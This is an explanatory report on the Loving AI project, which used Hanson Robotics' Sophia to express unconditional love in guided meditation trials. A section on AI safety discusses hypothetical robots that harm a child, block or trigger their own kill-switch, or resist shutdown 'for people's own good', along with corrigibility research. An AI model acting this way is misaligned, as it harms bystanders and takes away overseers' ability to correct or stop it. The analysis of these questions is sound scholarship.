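# The Loving AI project: how Julia Mossbridge, Ben Goertzel and Hanson Robotics set out to build AI that expresses unconditional love

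## Who started Loving AI, and who paid for it?

Loving AI was a small research project that tried to make a humanoid robot express unconditional love toward the people it talked with. Its team wrote control software for Sophia, a robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, and used it in 2017 and 2018 to guide people through conversation and meditation. The project's full name was "Developing LOVING INtelligent General AIs", which early publicity shortened to LOVING AIs.

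### The people and organisations

Julia Mossbridge, a cognitive neuroscientist, led the project. She holds a master's degree in neuroscience from the University of California San Francisco and a doctorate in communication sciences and disorders from Northwestern University, according to the notes for SingularityNET's podcast episode *AGI & Unconditional Love* (2018). She also writes on precognition, the claimed ability to sense events before they happen, and co-wrote *The Premonition Code*. In January 2017 she directed the Innovation Lab at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), a California nonprofit that describes its subject as consciousness and "the science of inner knowing". The institute's list of papers includes one on "psi performance" in smartphone tests. Psi is the umbrella term for telepathy, precognition and the like.

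Mossbridge did not present herself as an AI specialist. In an interview on the podcast Human Current, which IONS quoted in *Can Robots Teach You to Love?* (2018), she said she had joined as a human being who saw AI's potential future as disastrous and hoped to shift it. The podcast's summary, *Loving AIs*, lists a second job title for her, "lead Robot Psychologist" at Hanson Robotics.

The AI came from Ben Goertzel, the co-leader. A mathematician by training, he was then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics and chairman of the OpenCog Foundation, according to Integral Life's *Ben Goertzel*. His main interest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle many kinds of task, including new ones, as a person can. Ordinary AI programs of that period did one kind of job, such as recommending films. OpenCog is Goertzel's open-source framework for building an AGI. It combines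 several methods (probabilistic logic, evolutionary learning, pattern mining, neural networks) around a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace. *Love in A.I*, Barbour's report on a talk that Mossbridge and Goertzel gave in San Francisco, assigns the body to Hanson, the mind to Goertzel and the heart to Mossbridge.

David Hanson, the former Disney Imagineer who created Sophia, modelled the robot partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife, Greshko (2018) reported in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human*. Sophia was new when Loving AI began, having first run in early 2016 and made its public debut that March at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. A few days later, according to *Sophia Robot*, it sang Björk's "All Is Full of Love" to a festival crowd in Hong Kong. Hanson Robotics now cites Loving AI as an example of Sophia's use in research.

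Goertzel, Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Hanson Robotics had worked together on robots meant to form emotional bonds before Loving AI began. In a first-person note on LittleSis, an online database of business and political connections, Goertzel describes a Hong Kong government-backed grant of 2013–14 for toy robots that would "Learn, Communicate, Emotionally Bond and Display Individual Personalities". Yu was principal investigator, Goertzel's companies were the lead sponsor, Hanson Robotics took part, and the grant paid six programmers to work on OpenCog. Mossbridge and IONS appear to have been new to the group.

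### Whose idea it was

Mossbridge gave an early account in an interview for The Daily Beast's *Can Your Robot Love You?* at the end of January 2017. She said her background was in neuroscience and psychology, so she had partnered with Goertzel and Eddie Monroe, who were both already working on OpenCog. Together they had applied for seed funding and received enough for a first year. By this account, she started with an aim, then looked for people with the technical skill to pursue it, and then sought money.

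By September, Mossbridge was telling the story in a different order. In *Building What We Struggle to Be* (2017), a post for the IONS blog, she wrote that unconditional love had become a priority for her "ever since some donors approached me with seed funding". The donors wanted a series of projects on the power of unconditional love. She did not say they had asked for anything involving AI. She presented the robot as her own idea, reasoning that people are not very good at feeling unconditional love, so perhaps AI could help them experience receiving it. This fits her later account in *What is Unconditional Love?* (2022), where she described the work with Sophia as one of several studies on the subject that she had led with other researchers.

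Forbes published a third version in August 2018. In *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia’s Robot Love*, Stone (2018) reported that someone had "challenged" Mossbridge two years earlier to see whether she could program unconditional love into AI. Mossbridge recalled answering that it sounded crazy, "But maybe…". Stone credited her with naming the project but did not identify the challenger.

In September 2018, Goertzel wrote that he had conceived the project. Barbour had already given this some support by tracing the project's beginning to Goertzel's involvement with Hanson Robotics. But that same month SingularityNET, the AI marketplace company Goertzel heads, introduced Mossbridge on its podcast as the principal founder of Loving AI. A year earlier, in the project's first research report, *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017), he had used the plural, writing "We started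 with the idea" of AIs that express unconditional love. The report lists Mossbridge as project leader and Goertzel as project co-leader and lead AI advisor.

Mossbridge's versions are compatible with one another. Donors could have approached her with a broad purpose and some money, and she could then have found two partners and applied formally with them. The unnamed challenger might have been one of the donors, but could equally have been Goertzel, in which case his claim and hers would describe the same conversation. The people involved do not seem to have published a proposal, grant letter or other document from 2016 that would show what happened.

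The idea probably had two sources. Goertzel had been working for years on robots that bond with people, but the description of his earlier grant doesn't mention unconditional love. That theme came from the donors and Mossbridge. Combining it with Hanson's robot and OpenCog probably took both Goertzel and Mossbridge, and each could honestly remember having started the project. There is no real dispute that Mossbridge ran it, since the descriptions from 2017 and 2018 put her in charge.

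The accounts also largely agree on when the project started. Mossbridge already had her first year's funding by the end of January 2017. On 28 September 2017, she placed the donors' approach "in the last year", which points to the autumn of 2016 or a little later. Stone's "two years ago", from August 2018, points to the summer of 2016. These phrases are too loose to fix a month, but together they place the start in the second half of 2016. The public work came later. IONS was still calling Loving AI "a new project" in its April blog post *Loving Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and the team first tried its software on outside participants that September.

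### The money

The fullest statement about funding is one sentence in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues for a 2018 machine-learning conference. The paper says the work had funding from the Hummingbird Foundation through IONS, Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation and SingularityNET. This could mean that the last three organizations were funders themselves, or that the foundation's money passed through all four. The first reading is more likely, because the acknowledgments thank "our generous funders" in the plural.

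If that is right, the Hummingbird Foundation was the only funder on the list from outside the collaboration. Goertzel held a senior position in each of the other three, and Hanson, whose company was one of them, co-wrote the paper. This is fairly ordinary for a small project that depends on its partners' technology, but it means that organisations with an interest in Sophia and OpenCog helped pay for the research on them. Some support came in kind. Stone reported that Hanson Robotics provided a Sophia, and Yu and students from his laboratory helped run the first trials.

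The project may also have had two private donors, Jim and Christina Grote. In their 2017 acknowledgments, Goertzel and colleagues thanked the Grotes first, followed by a long list of others, for "support and contributions". Most of the others had worked on the project, so the acknowledgment alone does not show that the Grotes gave money. Mossbridge's slides for a 2023 talk, *Spirituality & Tech*, make it more likely, because she listed the couple among her funders, along with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Cook County Department of Corrections and a donor named Eugene Jhong. However, the talk covered several of her projects, and she did not specify which funders supported which projects.

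The Grotes may have been the donors who approached Mossbridge in 2016, and they may have given the money through the Hummingbird Foundation. This is a guess based on these details, as no public document appears to connect the couple with the foundation.

Neither the team nor IONS seems to have published the amount of the seed funding or of any later contribution. Mossbridge called the seed funding a "tiny amount", so small that she had doubted the team could achieve anything with it in a year, and she said the team included "several remarkable volunteers". For comparison, The Daily Beast opened its interview with her by reporting that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network were each committing $10 million to research on keeping AI ethical. Nothing about Loving AI suggests a budget near that size.

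### The team and its move to Lia, Inc.

The affiliations listed in the 2017 report and the 2018 paper show how the project's institutional base changed in about a year.

| Person | Part in the project | Affiliation, September 2017 | Affiliation, 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Mossbridge | Project leader | IONS; Mossbridge Institute | Northwestern University; Lia, Inc. |
| Ben Goertzel | Co-leader, lead AI advisor | Hanson Robotics; OpenCog Foundation | Hanson Robotics; SingularityNET |
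| Eddie Monroe | Technical lead | IONS; OpenCog Foundation | Lia, Inc. |
| David Hanson | Creator of Sophia | Hanson Robotics | Hanson Robotics |
| Gino Yu | Partner for the Hong Kong trials | Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Hong Kong Polytechnic University |
| Ralf Mayet | Robot software and operation | Thanked, not an author | Hanson Robotics |
| Goldie Nejat | Co-author | Not mentioned | University of Toronto |

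Monroe led the work of adapting the AI and the robot-control software for the project. Mayet, a developer at Hanson Robotics, ran the robot with him in the first trials and was second author of the 2018 paper. Nejat, from Toronto's department of mechanical and industrial engineering, was also a co-author of that paper, which does not specify her contribution.

Mossbridge and colleagues credited Carole Griggs and Ted Strauss, who did not co-write either document, with writing the meditations and conversations that made up much of what participants heard. In *LovingAI*, Griggs said her part was to write conversations that expressed unconditional love. She based them on iConscious, a model of human development she had co-created, and called it the foundation of Sophia's dialogue design. Tesfa Yohannes and Mitiku Yohannes trained the neural network that the team used in 2018 to read emotions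 from faces.

Lia, Inc. is the least documented of the organisations. The 2018 paper places it in Sebastopol, California, and lists Mossbridge and Monroe under it. By September of that year, SingularityNET was describing Loving AI as a collaboration between itself, Hanson Robotics and Lia, with IONS no longer among the partners. There appears to be no public record of who owned Lia, what it sold, if anything, or why Mossbridge and Monroe moved the work there. A company would have suited software that the team hoped to put into toys and screen avatars as well as full-sized robots, but neither of them seems to have given that as the reason.

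Mossbridge remained a fellow at IONS after the change, and the foundation's money had come through the institute. In June 2020, an IONS scientist wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Safety* that Mossbridge "is working on" unconditional love in AI with Sophia (Delorme, 2020). That may have been out of date, since the team's last known experiment with the robot took place in June 2018, and by 2022 Mossbridge was referring to "the years since those studies".

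### The XPRIZE entry

The team also sought prize money from the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a four-year, $5 million competition for AI that tackles a large social problem. Teams chose their own goals, and the grand prize was $3 million. In September 2017 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that they were entering the Loving AI robots and would explore adding IBM's Watson tools to the software.

The timing is odd, because XPRIZE says teams had to submit their plans by 1 March 2017. It admitted latecomers in two "wild card" rounds, three teams in the first and four in the second, but Loving AI was not among them. Yet Stone reported in August 2018 that the project was in the competition's second round. If she was right, the team had probably registered before the March deadline, perhaps under another name, and "entering" in September probably referred to the progress report due that month.

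Judges had cut the field from 147 teams to 59 in December 2017 (XPRIZE, 2017), and the three latecomers brought it to 62. In November 2018 the judges cut it again, to 30. Loving AI was not in the top ten in either year, which ruled it out of the 2018 milestone awards. XPRIZE (2018) did not name the other 20 remaining teams, so it is unclear whether the project was eliminated then or later.

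## What did the project mean by AI that loves unconditionally?

Mossbridge's idea of unconditional love stayed fairly steady. In 2018 she told Stone it was "a no-strings-attached subjective experience". She later described it in *Spirituality & Tech* as deep affection, acceptance and gratitude that do not depend on the loved one's qualities or actions. It does not mean approval; in an interview with Baer (2017), she said one could love a person without strings and still be angry with them.

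Mossbridge and her colleagues used "loving AI" inconsistently, to mean an AI that itself loves people, an AI that expresses love whether or not it has any, or a way of helping a person feel loved and grow as a result. One can be true without another, as when an actor expresses love without feeling it or a child fails to notice a parent's love. They also require different evidence. A questionnaire can show that someone feels loved, but to show that an AI loves, a researcher would have to examine its goals and perhaps settle whether it has experiences.

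### From a loving machine to a loved person

In January 2017 Mossbridge put the machine's own love first. She told The Daily Beast that the team was thinking about how to program the experience of unconditional love, and how to convey it so that other people felt it too. The article described the project's goal as AI with general intelligence and "a radically positive attitude toward life, humanity and themselves". In April the Institute of Noetic Sciences asked whether anyone could create an AI that loves unconditionally, with human welfare "coded into its very heart".

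By September the goal had become more modest. In a section of their report headed "Psychologically and Socially Better-Off Humans", Goertzel and colleagues wrote about using robots to "express unconditional love toward humans", and about improving people's well-being and advancing their states of consciousness. Three days later Mossbridge wrote that the software's goal was to help people feel loved. Both texts came out after the Hong Kong pilot, so the team may have been adjusting its goal to what a pilot with human participants could show.

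Goertzel said the pilot had changed his mind, giving him a "more refined" idea than AIs that express unconditional love. He thought a robot could accept people unconditionally, sometimes better than other people can, because people often feel judged by one another. It could patiently help them untie "their mental and physical knots", since it does not get bored. It could also give them the experience of being seen, even when it did not fully understand them, partly by following their gaze and copying their expressions and blinks. A robot could do all this without loving anyone, and because it cannot judge people, its acceptance means less than that of someone who could have judged them and chose not to.

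After the pilot, Mossbridge said Sophia had come close to being a "perfect mirror", though the team had not set out to build one. She defined a perfect mirror as one that sets aside its own thoughts and feelings, listens closely without judgment, and does not try to fix the other person. It also accepts who they are now while holding on to the idea that their hopes for change can come true. Sophia could do much of this because it had few thoughts or feelings of its own to set aside. The last condition is harder to meet because it involves an attitude toward the person's future.

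Goertzel also offered a version he called "cosmic", in which people working with an accepting AI feel the universe's love for them. Monroe wrote of Sophia as a conduit to something greater. In later slides, Mossbridge presents agape as a natural force that humans do not generate, alongside wind and gravity. If love already exists in the universe, a robot can pass it on without producing it, and the difference between having love and expressing it matters much less. That may be why the team rarely separated the two, though readers who do not share this metaphysics still need to.

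The idea of a machine that loves persisted in some descriptions of the project. In March 2018 the Institute of Noetic Sciences asked why it mattered for AIs to experience unconditional love, while the research paper later that year was about helping people reach certain states of mind. *30. Emotional and loving AI with Julia Mossbridge*, an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast (Byford and Mossbridge, 2019), described a project to bring unconditional love into AI, "especially artificial general intelligence". An undated biography on an interview site, BatGap's *The Science of Unconditional Love*, still describes Mossbridge as leading work toward "an unconditionally loving robot". Roughly, the research documents emphasized the person, while the publicity emphasized the machine. Any love in Sophia's lines came first from the people who wrote them, such as Griggs.

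### Love as an "evolutionary hack"

In the January 2017 interview, Mossbridge gave her main argument for putting love into a machine. She reasoned that nobody can predict what human cultures will produce, so the species needed a way to survive that did not depend on the particulars. Hard-wired "if… then" rules work only up to some limit of complexity, and cars, drones and mobile phones have existed for almost no evolutionary time. People do seem to have something like a rule against hurting others unless necessary, but she did not count that as love, which she said adds deep trust and help in hard times that nobody foresaw. She compared love to a sensor for such times, a feeling that energises people and lets them use problem-solving abilities they did not know they had. She called this a sophisticated and efficient "evolutionary hack", and thought it would also improve AI by helping it solve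 problems more creatively.

The point about rules is a good one, because a list of forbidden acts gives a robot no guidance in situations the list doesn't cover. A robot that wants people to do well can at least consider what would help. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made the same contrast in *Super-intelligent Machines Must Love All Humans*, an undated slide for the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. He wrote that designers should give machines "not laws, but emotions", by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper.

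The step from evolution to AI design is much weaker. Human love mostly goes to children, partners and friends, and biologists usually explain it by its advantage to the carer's own genes, not to the species. So evolution may have produced a love that works because it is selective, which is poor evidence for unconditional love. Love among humans also helps humans survive, so copying it faithfully in AIs would lead them to help one another. Directing that love at people is a separate design decision that can't be based on the evolutionary account. It is also unclear how being energised would help a program, since Goertzel counted it as an advantage that the AI never gets bored or impatient.

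Mossbridge's argument survives only as a suggestion about which goal to give an AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a much better-known figure who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has since advocated the same goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems now mainly pursue whatever goals people give them, not human well-being. In October 2026 he urged developers to build in a lasting concern for people, but he questioned whether it would endure in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). Mossbridge's argument does not address that problem.

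Mossbridge presented the idea that love helps solve AI problems as a hypothesis. She called it an empirical question and said, "I could be wrong." Her evidence came from watching people at work, who became more productive and creative when they experienced unconditional love. The team does not seem to have tested the claim on an AI. Its software chose Sophia's actions by matching them to contexts, and Mossbridge and colleagues called this part of the software "relatively simple rule-based AI", so the trials could not have compared love with rules.

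### Starting at the top of Maslow's hierarchy

For the human side of the project, the team used psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Maslow ranked human needs from the physiological up through safety, love and belonging, esteem and self-actualization, and later added self-transcendence at the top. Mossbridge and colleagues defined self-transcendence as detaching from one's own importance, seeing other people's perspectives and caring about them. The hierarchy therefore includes both a need to be loved and, at its peak, an expansive love for others. The team hoped that some experience of being loved by a robot would help people develop that love for others.

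Goertzel and colleagues began at the top of the hierarchy of needs because they thought progress there could "bootstrap" the needs lower down, and because people at that stage would do more for others. They granted that there was a case for the usual advice to see to food, safety and company first. Almost every method of self-development they knew of centered on compassionate interaction, so a compassionate robot was a convenient platform for trying out many of them. The 2018 paper adds the practical reason that people traditionally learn the relevant meditative, listening and eye-gazing practices within sight of a teacher, at least at first, and a robot with a face could take the teacher's place.

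They mostly cited studies of people in difficult circumstances, including patients with incurable illnesses, people with HIV, homeless adults and Korean family caregivers, that link self-transcendence with coping or well-being. The most relevant study, by Cassandra Vieten and colleagues in 2013, followed people through a year-long community programme. Those who were more involved had larger improvements in physical and emotional health, and the statistical analysis linked involvement to these improvements through changes in self-transcendence. Several of the researchers, including Delorme, belonged to IONS. The finding fits the bootstrapping idea, but it could also mean that people who start to feel better find it easier to look beyond themselves.

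A year of practice in a community is also very different from a short talk with a robot. Mossbridge and colleagues wrote that even brief access to self-transcendent states improves well-being. Of the works they cited for this, a study of the hallucinogen psilocybin most clearly concerns a brief experience, and the change it reported was in a personality trait, openness. This evidence was a reasonable basis for starting a pilot, but it gave little support to the hopes the team attached to it.

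Goertzel and colleagues hoped that, "in the ultimate extension", everyone on the planet would have one or more robot or avatar companions. The companions would stay with people as they went about their lives, give them love and understanding, and guide them along "appropriate pathways" toward self-actualization. The team expected this to make people happier and more focused on helping others. It did not discuss who would decide which pathways were appropriate, which seems a serious omission for a system meant to advise all of humanity.

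### Love as a route to AI safety

In 2018 Mossbridge expressed the hope of shifting AI away from a disastrous future. This could happen in two ways, one of which is by changing people. She told Baer that a tool for teaching unconditional love would help create a world where people mostly use technology to help and not to hurt. The tool would need to have a lasting effect on a great many users, including those who build and control AI, but it would not need to love anyone itself.

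The other approach, which Delorme set out in June 2020, was to put unconditional love into the AI's own goals. He imagined a household robot whose utility function, the score it tries to maximise, rewards cleaning. When guests bring curious children, the robot might push a child who gets in its way. If the robot has a kill-switch, it has a reason to stop anyone from reaching it, because it cannot clean when it is off. If the designers reward it for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself as soon as it starts. They could make it indifferent to being switched off, but Delorme thought that self-replicating AIs would probably not pass indifference on, because it does nothing for their "offspring". He argued that an AI that loved people unconditionally would want them to be truly happy and at peace, so it would let them switch it off when they saw danger, and would switch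 itself off if it realised it was unreliable.

Up to the last step, this follows a well-known problem in AI safety. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises the conditions Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, make any agents it creates corrigible too, and otherwise pursue its goal. Each of Delorme's three failures breaks one of these conditions. His loving AI would also break one, by sometimes switching itself off, but that may not be a fault. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to bring on a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

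Love alone does not make an AI accept being switched off. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing also proposes love as an AI's final goal. He takes love's essential feature to be investment in another's well-being for their own sake, and he points out that loving someone does not always mean giving them what they want. A loving AI that was sure it knew best could therefore resist shutdown for people's own good, as a parent holds on to a toddler near a road. Prinzing could reply that autonomy is part of well-being, so a loving AI would be reluctant to overrule people. That helps, but the AI would still treat the off-switch as one consideration among several.

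Delorme's example works mainly because his AI "realizes it is not reliable". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why with a simple model. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to a person, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the person knows which case it is, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might stop the action by mistake. The model assumes that the robot is already trying to do what is good for the person. Delorme's proposal needs this too, and *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that getting an AI to do it is itself an open problem.

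He admitted that whether anyone can implement unconditional love "remains an open question". He suggested equating it with the belief that "all is one", which might serve as a simple utility function without relying on human ethics. This looks unpromising, because a belief does not determine what a robot does unless the robot also has a goal. The cleaning robot could accept that all is one and go on cleaning. The belief could instead be made into a single score to maximise, but *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function of this kind can meet all five of the 2015 conditions across a broad class of environments, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward.

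Delorme cited Loving AI as an attempt to implement unconditional love, but described it in the next sentence as a study of how robots can communicate love, which is a different problem. All seven hypotheses in the 2018 paper are about the participants' feelings, heart rhythms and facial emotions, and whether eye contact made a difference. None concerns what the AI would do if its goals conflicted with a person's interests, and the team does not appear to have run any test with an off-switch.

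### Whether a machine can only simulate love

In his report on a 2017 talk by Mossbridge and Goertzel in San Francisco, Barbour asked how anyone could tell a program's love from an elaborate copy. Mossbridge answered that "we don't know how to do this with other beings" either. Barbour wrote that she thought people must ultimately rely on trust, followed by further analysis. In the 2019 podcast, she similarly suggested that people might have to use intuition to recognise consciousness in an AI.

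People cannot observe each other's love directly, but they have reasons to trust each other that do not apply to Sophia. They share a biology and a kind of upbringing, and they can see what someone gives up for them. Trust makes sense when the inner workings cannot be examined, but the team could largely examine Sophia's and knew that its own members had written her loving words.

Mossbridge gave a better answer that November, when Baer raised the worry that Sophia could not return affection. She said she had a lizard that seemed to love her, though rationally she assumed it saw her as a blur that supplied crickets, and it still felt good to hold. She added that Hanson liked to leave the gears in his robots' heads uncovered so that people would remember what they were talking to, and that the robot offered a demonstration of unconditional love. This answer accepts that Sophia could not return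 affection, but keeps the part of the project that the trials could test. A person can benefit from a demonstration, as from a play, without believing that the performer means it.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask instead whether a person can love the machine. They write about chatbot companions such as Replika, not about Loving AI. They accept that software does not love its users, and argue that users cannot be friends to the software either. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the friend has a good of its own. A camel has one because its eating and drinking serve its own life, whatever use people make of it, while what counts as good for a car depends on what people want cars for. Lott and Hasselberger put chatbots and the characters they play in the same category as cars, because companies design both to serve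 users.

Mossbridge would probably reject Lott and Hasselberger's idea of love. Her definition does not depend on the qualities of the thing loved, so a person can love Sophia, and her 2018 paper counts unconditional love for robots and other inanimate objects among the feelings related to self-transcendence. Delorme's argument, however, depends on a definition closer to Lott and Hasselberger's, because an AI with affection and acceptance but no concern for what is good for people would have no reason to let them switch it off.

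Their objection hardly applies to a short guided meditation, which does not require Sophia to be anyone's friend. It applies much more to the plan for lifelong companions. Others have since built a business on chatbot companions, and Lott and Hasselberger cite an estimate of 25 million users for Replika alone. They argue that people flourish by loving as well as by being loved, and that friendship teaches patience, forgiveness and sacrifice because we have to consider what is good for the friend. A companion that exists for its user's benefit does not require this, they argue, and may encourage self-absorption. Goertzel and colleagues expected companions to turn people outward, toward causes beyond themselves. Sessions of 15 or 25 minutes were too short to show which view was right.

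## What did the team build, and what did its trials with Sophia find?

In a session, one participant sat facing Sophia, a head and torso on a table, for 10 to 25 minutes. Google's speech-to-text service transcribed what the participant said. A dialogue program compared the text with a script and picked a prewritten line, which Sophia spoke in a synthetic voice built from recordings of a woman. Meanwhile, a camera followed the participant's face, and motors pulled cords under Sophia's rubber skin to copy the expression.

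In the pilot, Sophia asked people about awareness and consciousness and then led them through meditation, visualisation and relaxation. It paused for a set time after each instruction, but moved on sooner if the person spoke. Quartz reported that at a public demonstration in Hong Kong that December, it told a woman with closed eyes, "Just notice the feeling of spacious emptiness."

Speech recognition was a weak point. Sophia often answered off topic at the demonstration, and Goertzel suspected the microphone. Many trial participants spoke English as a second language, which probably made recognition harder. Mossbridge and colleagues released videos of three complete sessions and acknowledged "obvious errors" in all of them, though all three participants reported more loving feelings afterwards. Such errors need not disrupt a guided meditation much, because the participant spends much of it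 listening in silence.

### From ChatScript to OpenPsi

The team used two control systems. The pilot and experiment 1 ran on ChatScript, a chatbot-writing tool in which an author pairs word patterns with replies. In a 2018 post, Goertzel called this a "relatively simple chat-bot type control script" and said it worked fine for such a narrow task. The 2017 report also listed the OpenCog engine and a new model of motivation and emotion among the sources of the robot's intelligence, but said some of this work would enter only later studies. By Goertzel's later account, the pilot did not depend on it.

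For experiment 2, the team moved to OpenCog and let its OpenPsi component direct the conversation. OpenPsi has a set of goals, each with an "urge" level showing how much it matters at that moment. Its rules take the form "context + action → goal satisfaction", and it searches for the action that best satisfies the goals with the highest urges in the current context.

In an invented example, the goal with the strongest urge is to lead a meditation. One rule might be "the participant has agreed to try + give the first instruction → meditation under way". If the participant says "I'm not sure", the context doesn't match and the rule can't apply. A rule for a different goal, such as putting the participant at ease, could then lead Sophia to explain the exercise first. Mossbridge and colleagues described OpenPsi as weighting parts of the dialogue in roughly this way, according to how willing participants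 sounded. Sophia's words came from Ghost, another OpenCog component, which held a fixed collection of phrases, sounds and facial movements.

OpenPsi descends from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, by way of Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, and treats an emotion as a pattern of settings that changes how a system perceives, thinks and acts. Goertzel and colleagues said they had extended it with ideas from Klaus Scherer's theory of how people appraise events. In March 2018, an OpenCog developer posting as "linas" said in the discussion *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand* (CICS-Oleg, 2018) that OpenPsi mixed together a rule selector and a model of human psychology, and that the model was "very naive". Another developer replied that the code already kept the two apart.

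The dispute matters little for the trials, which mainly needed the rule selector. Goertzel said the second round was "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog". OpenCog's advantage was that it let the team combine perception, speech and movement more flexibly than ChatScript had.

### Two ways of copying a face

The team wanted participants to feel connected to the robot and understood by it. They hoped that copying facial expressions would stimulate mirror neurons, brain cells that some researchers link to empathy, though they called this "an untested attempt".

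In experiment 1, a depth camera in Sophia's chest tracked the participant's features, and the robot immediately copied the movements as best it could, including blinks and closed eyes, without estimating what the person felt. Experiment 2 added that estimate. Webcams in Sophia's eyes, or on a laptop for the avatars, sent a small image of the face and 68 landmark points to a neural network, which estimated the probabilities of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and a neutral state. Ghost then played a prepared animation for the strongest of the seven, at a matching intensity, peaking about two seconds after the person's expression. It did not copy blinks or closed eyes.

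The 2018 paper describes Sophia matching whichever emotion was strongest, but Mossbridge later wrote that Sophia did not mirror anger or disgust. Leaving those out would make sense for a robot meant to be loving.

The network correctly classified 63.17% of the images held back from its training data, while guessing evenly among seven categories would score about 14%. It did best on happy faces and confused sadness with neutrality. The training data came from two collections, one of people moving from a neutral face to a full expression and one of pictures found through Google Image Search. The faces in neither collection closely resemble those of people coming out of a meditation, and the team does not seem to have checked the network's accuracy on its own participants.

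### The pilot and the eight-minute silence

In September 2017 the team tried the ChatScript version on ten people in Hong Kong. Mossbridge wrote that they were students and science-park workers who took part without pay. Each wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeats and answered questionnaires on love, mood and resilience before and after the conversation. On average they reported more love, especially toward robots, and a more pleasant mood afterward. Mossbridge said that every participant's heart rate fell.

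Goertzel and colleagues called the pilot "an exciting success" but its results "preliminary and inconclusive", because the study was very small and had no matched controls. An engineer had added facial mirroring to the robot the day before the pilot began, and the team added blink mirroring the night before the last three people came in. Mossbridge thought those three felt the strongest connection, but comparing three people with seven can't establish that the blink mirroring was the reason.

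One participant wrote "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire and said at the end that he felt disconnected from Sophia. His heart rate fell anyway, and his reported feelings of love rose. Mossbridge concluded, "He didn't want to be affected, but he was." The heart rate is weak support for this, since most people's hearts slow when they sit for 15 minutes. The love score is more interesting because he seemed to have little wish to flatter the robot.

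On the last day of the pilot, Monroe looked at his laptop in the corridor and saw that Sophia had said nothing for eight minutes. He refreshed the browser, which made no difference, then looked through the window in the door. The participant was sitting with his eyes closed, looking serene. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the new blink mirroring also copied closed eyes. Monroe hesitated to disturb them, but after a while he prompted the robot, and it carried on normally. The man later described a transcendent experience, which Monroe suspected might have been less profound if Sophia had "not 'malfunctioned'".

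Monroe's suspicion was probably right, which is a problem for the project. The software produced no speech during the silence, and the participant could not see the mirroring because his eyes were shut. He may still have felt accompanied, but a long, undisturbed meditation could account for much of what he felt, even without a robot present.

### The two experiments

Mossbridge and colleagues reported two larger rounds of trials in 2018. Experiment 1 took place at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2017, with 26 people who each received 40 Hong Kong dollars, about $5. For Experiment 2, in June 2018, the team recruited 36 people at Sofia University in Palo Alto, California, and analysed data from 35. Each person talked with the robot, with an avatar that had Sophia's face and voice, or with the voice alone from a laptop with a blank screen.

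It is unclear whether the 26 people include the pilot's ten. The payment suggests they don't, but Goertzel's 2018 post mentions only the pilot and the California round, which suggests experiment 1 was the pilot with more people added. If so, experiment 1 does not independently confirm the pilot's results.

The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large arising by chance if there were no real change. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

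| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 26 | 35 |
| Length of conversation | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Love | Up, p < 0.002 | Up, p < 0.05 |
| Unconditional love | Up, p < 0.02 | Up, p < 0.008 |
| Pleasant mood | Up, p < 0.005 | Not significant, p > 0.65 |
| Arousal | Not significant, p > 0.40 | Not significant, p > 0.35 |
| Heart-rate variability | Up, p < 0.02 | Not reported |
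| Anger in the face | Not reported | Down, p < 0.000002 |
| Disgust in the face | Not reported | Down, p < 0.03 |
| Sadness in the face | Not reported | Up, p < 0.005 |

"Love" here means loving feelings for people beyond one's immediate family, and "unconditional love" also covers animals and objects, including robots. Mossbridge and colleagues did not publish the size of the increases, but the p-values allow rough estimates. The average rise in love was about 0.7 of the standard deviation of people's changes in experiment 1 and about 0.35 in experiment 2. The rise in unconditional love was close to 0.5 in both experiments. These are moderate effects, and the consistency of the unconditional love result is probably the best thing in the data.

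Mood changed less consistently, improving clearly in Hong Kong but hardly at all in California, even after the team removed an outlier (p > 0.20). The team also interpreted the lack of change in arousal, meaning how activated people felt, in two incompatible ways. In 2017 Goertzel and colleagues welcomed it, reasoning that if every answer had moved in a positive direction, participants might have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A year later the team listed a fall in arousal among its hypotheses and reported it as unconfirmed.

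Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. The team interpreted its increase as a sign of lower cognitive load, or less mental effort. Slow breathing also raises it, and meditation often slows the breath, so the increase shows that people relaxed but not why.

### Why would sadness predict love?

In experiment 2, the team measured how far the network's happiness and sadness scores had moved from baseline when participants opened their eyes after the second of two meditations. The most unusual finding was that people whose sadness score rose more, and whose happiness score rose less or fell, tended to report a larger increase in love. Together, the two changes accounted for 31% of the variation between people in how much their loving feelings changed (r² = 0.311, p < 0.003).

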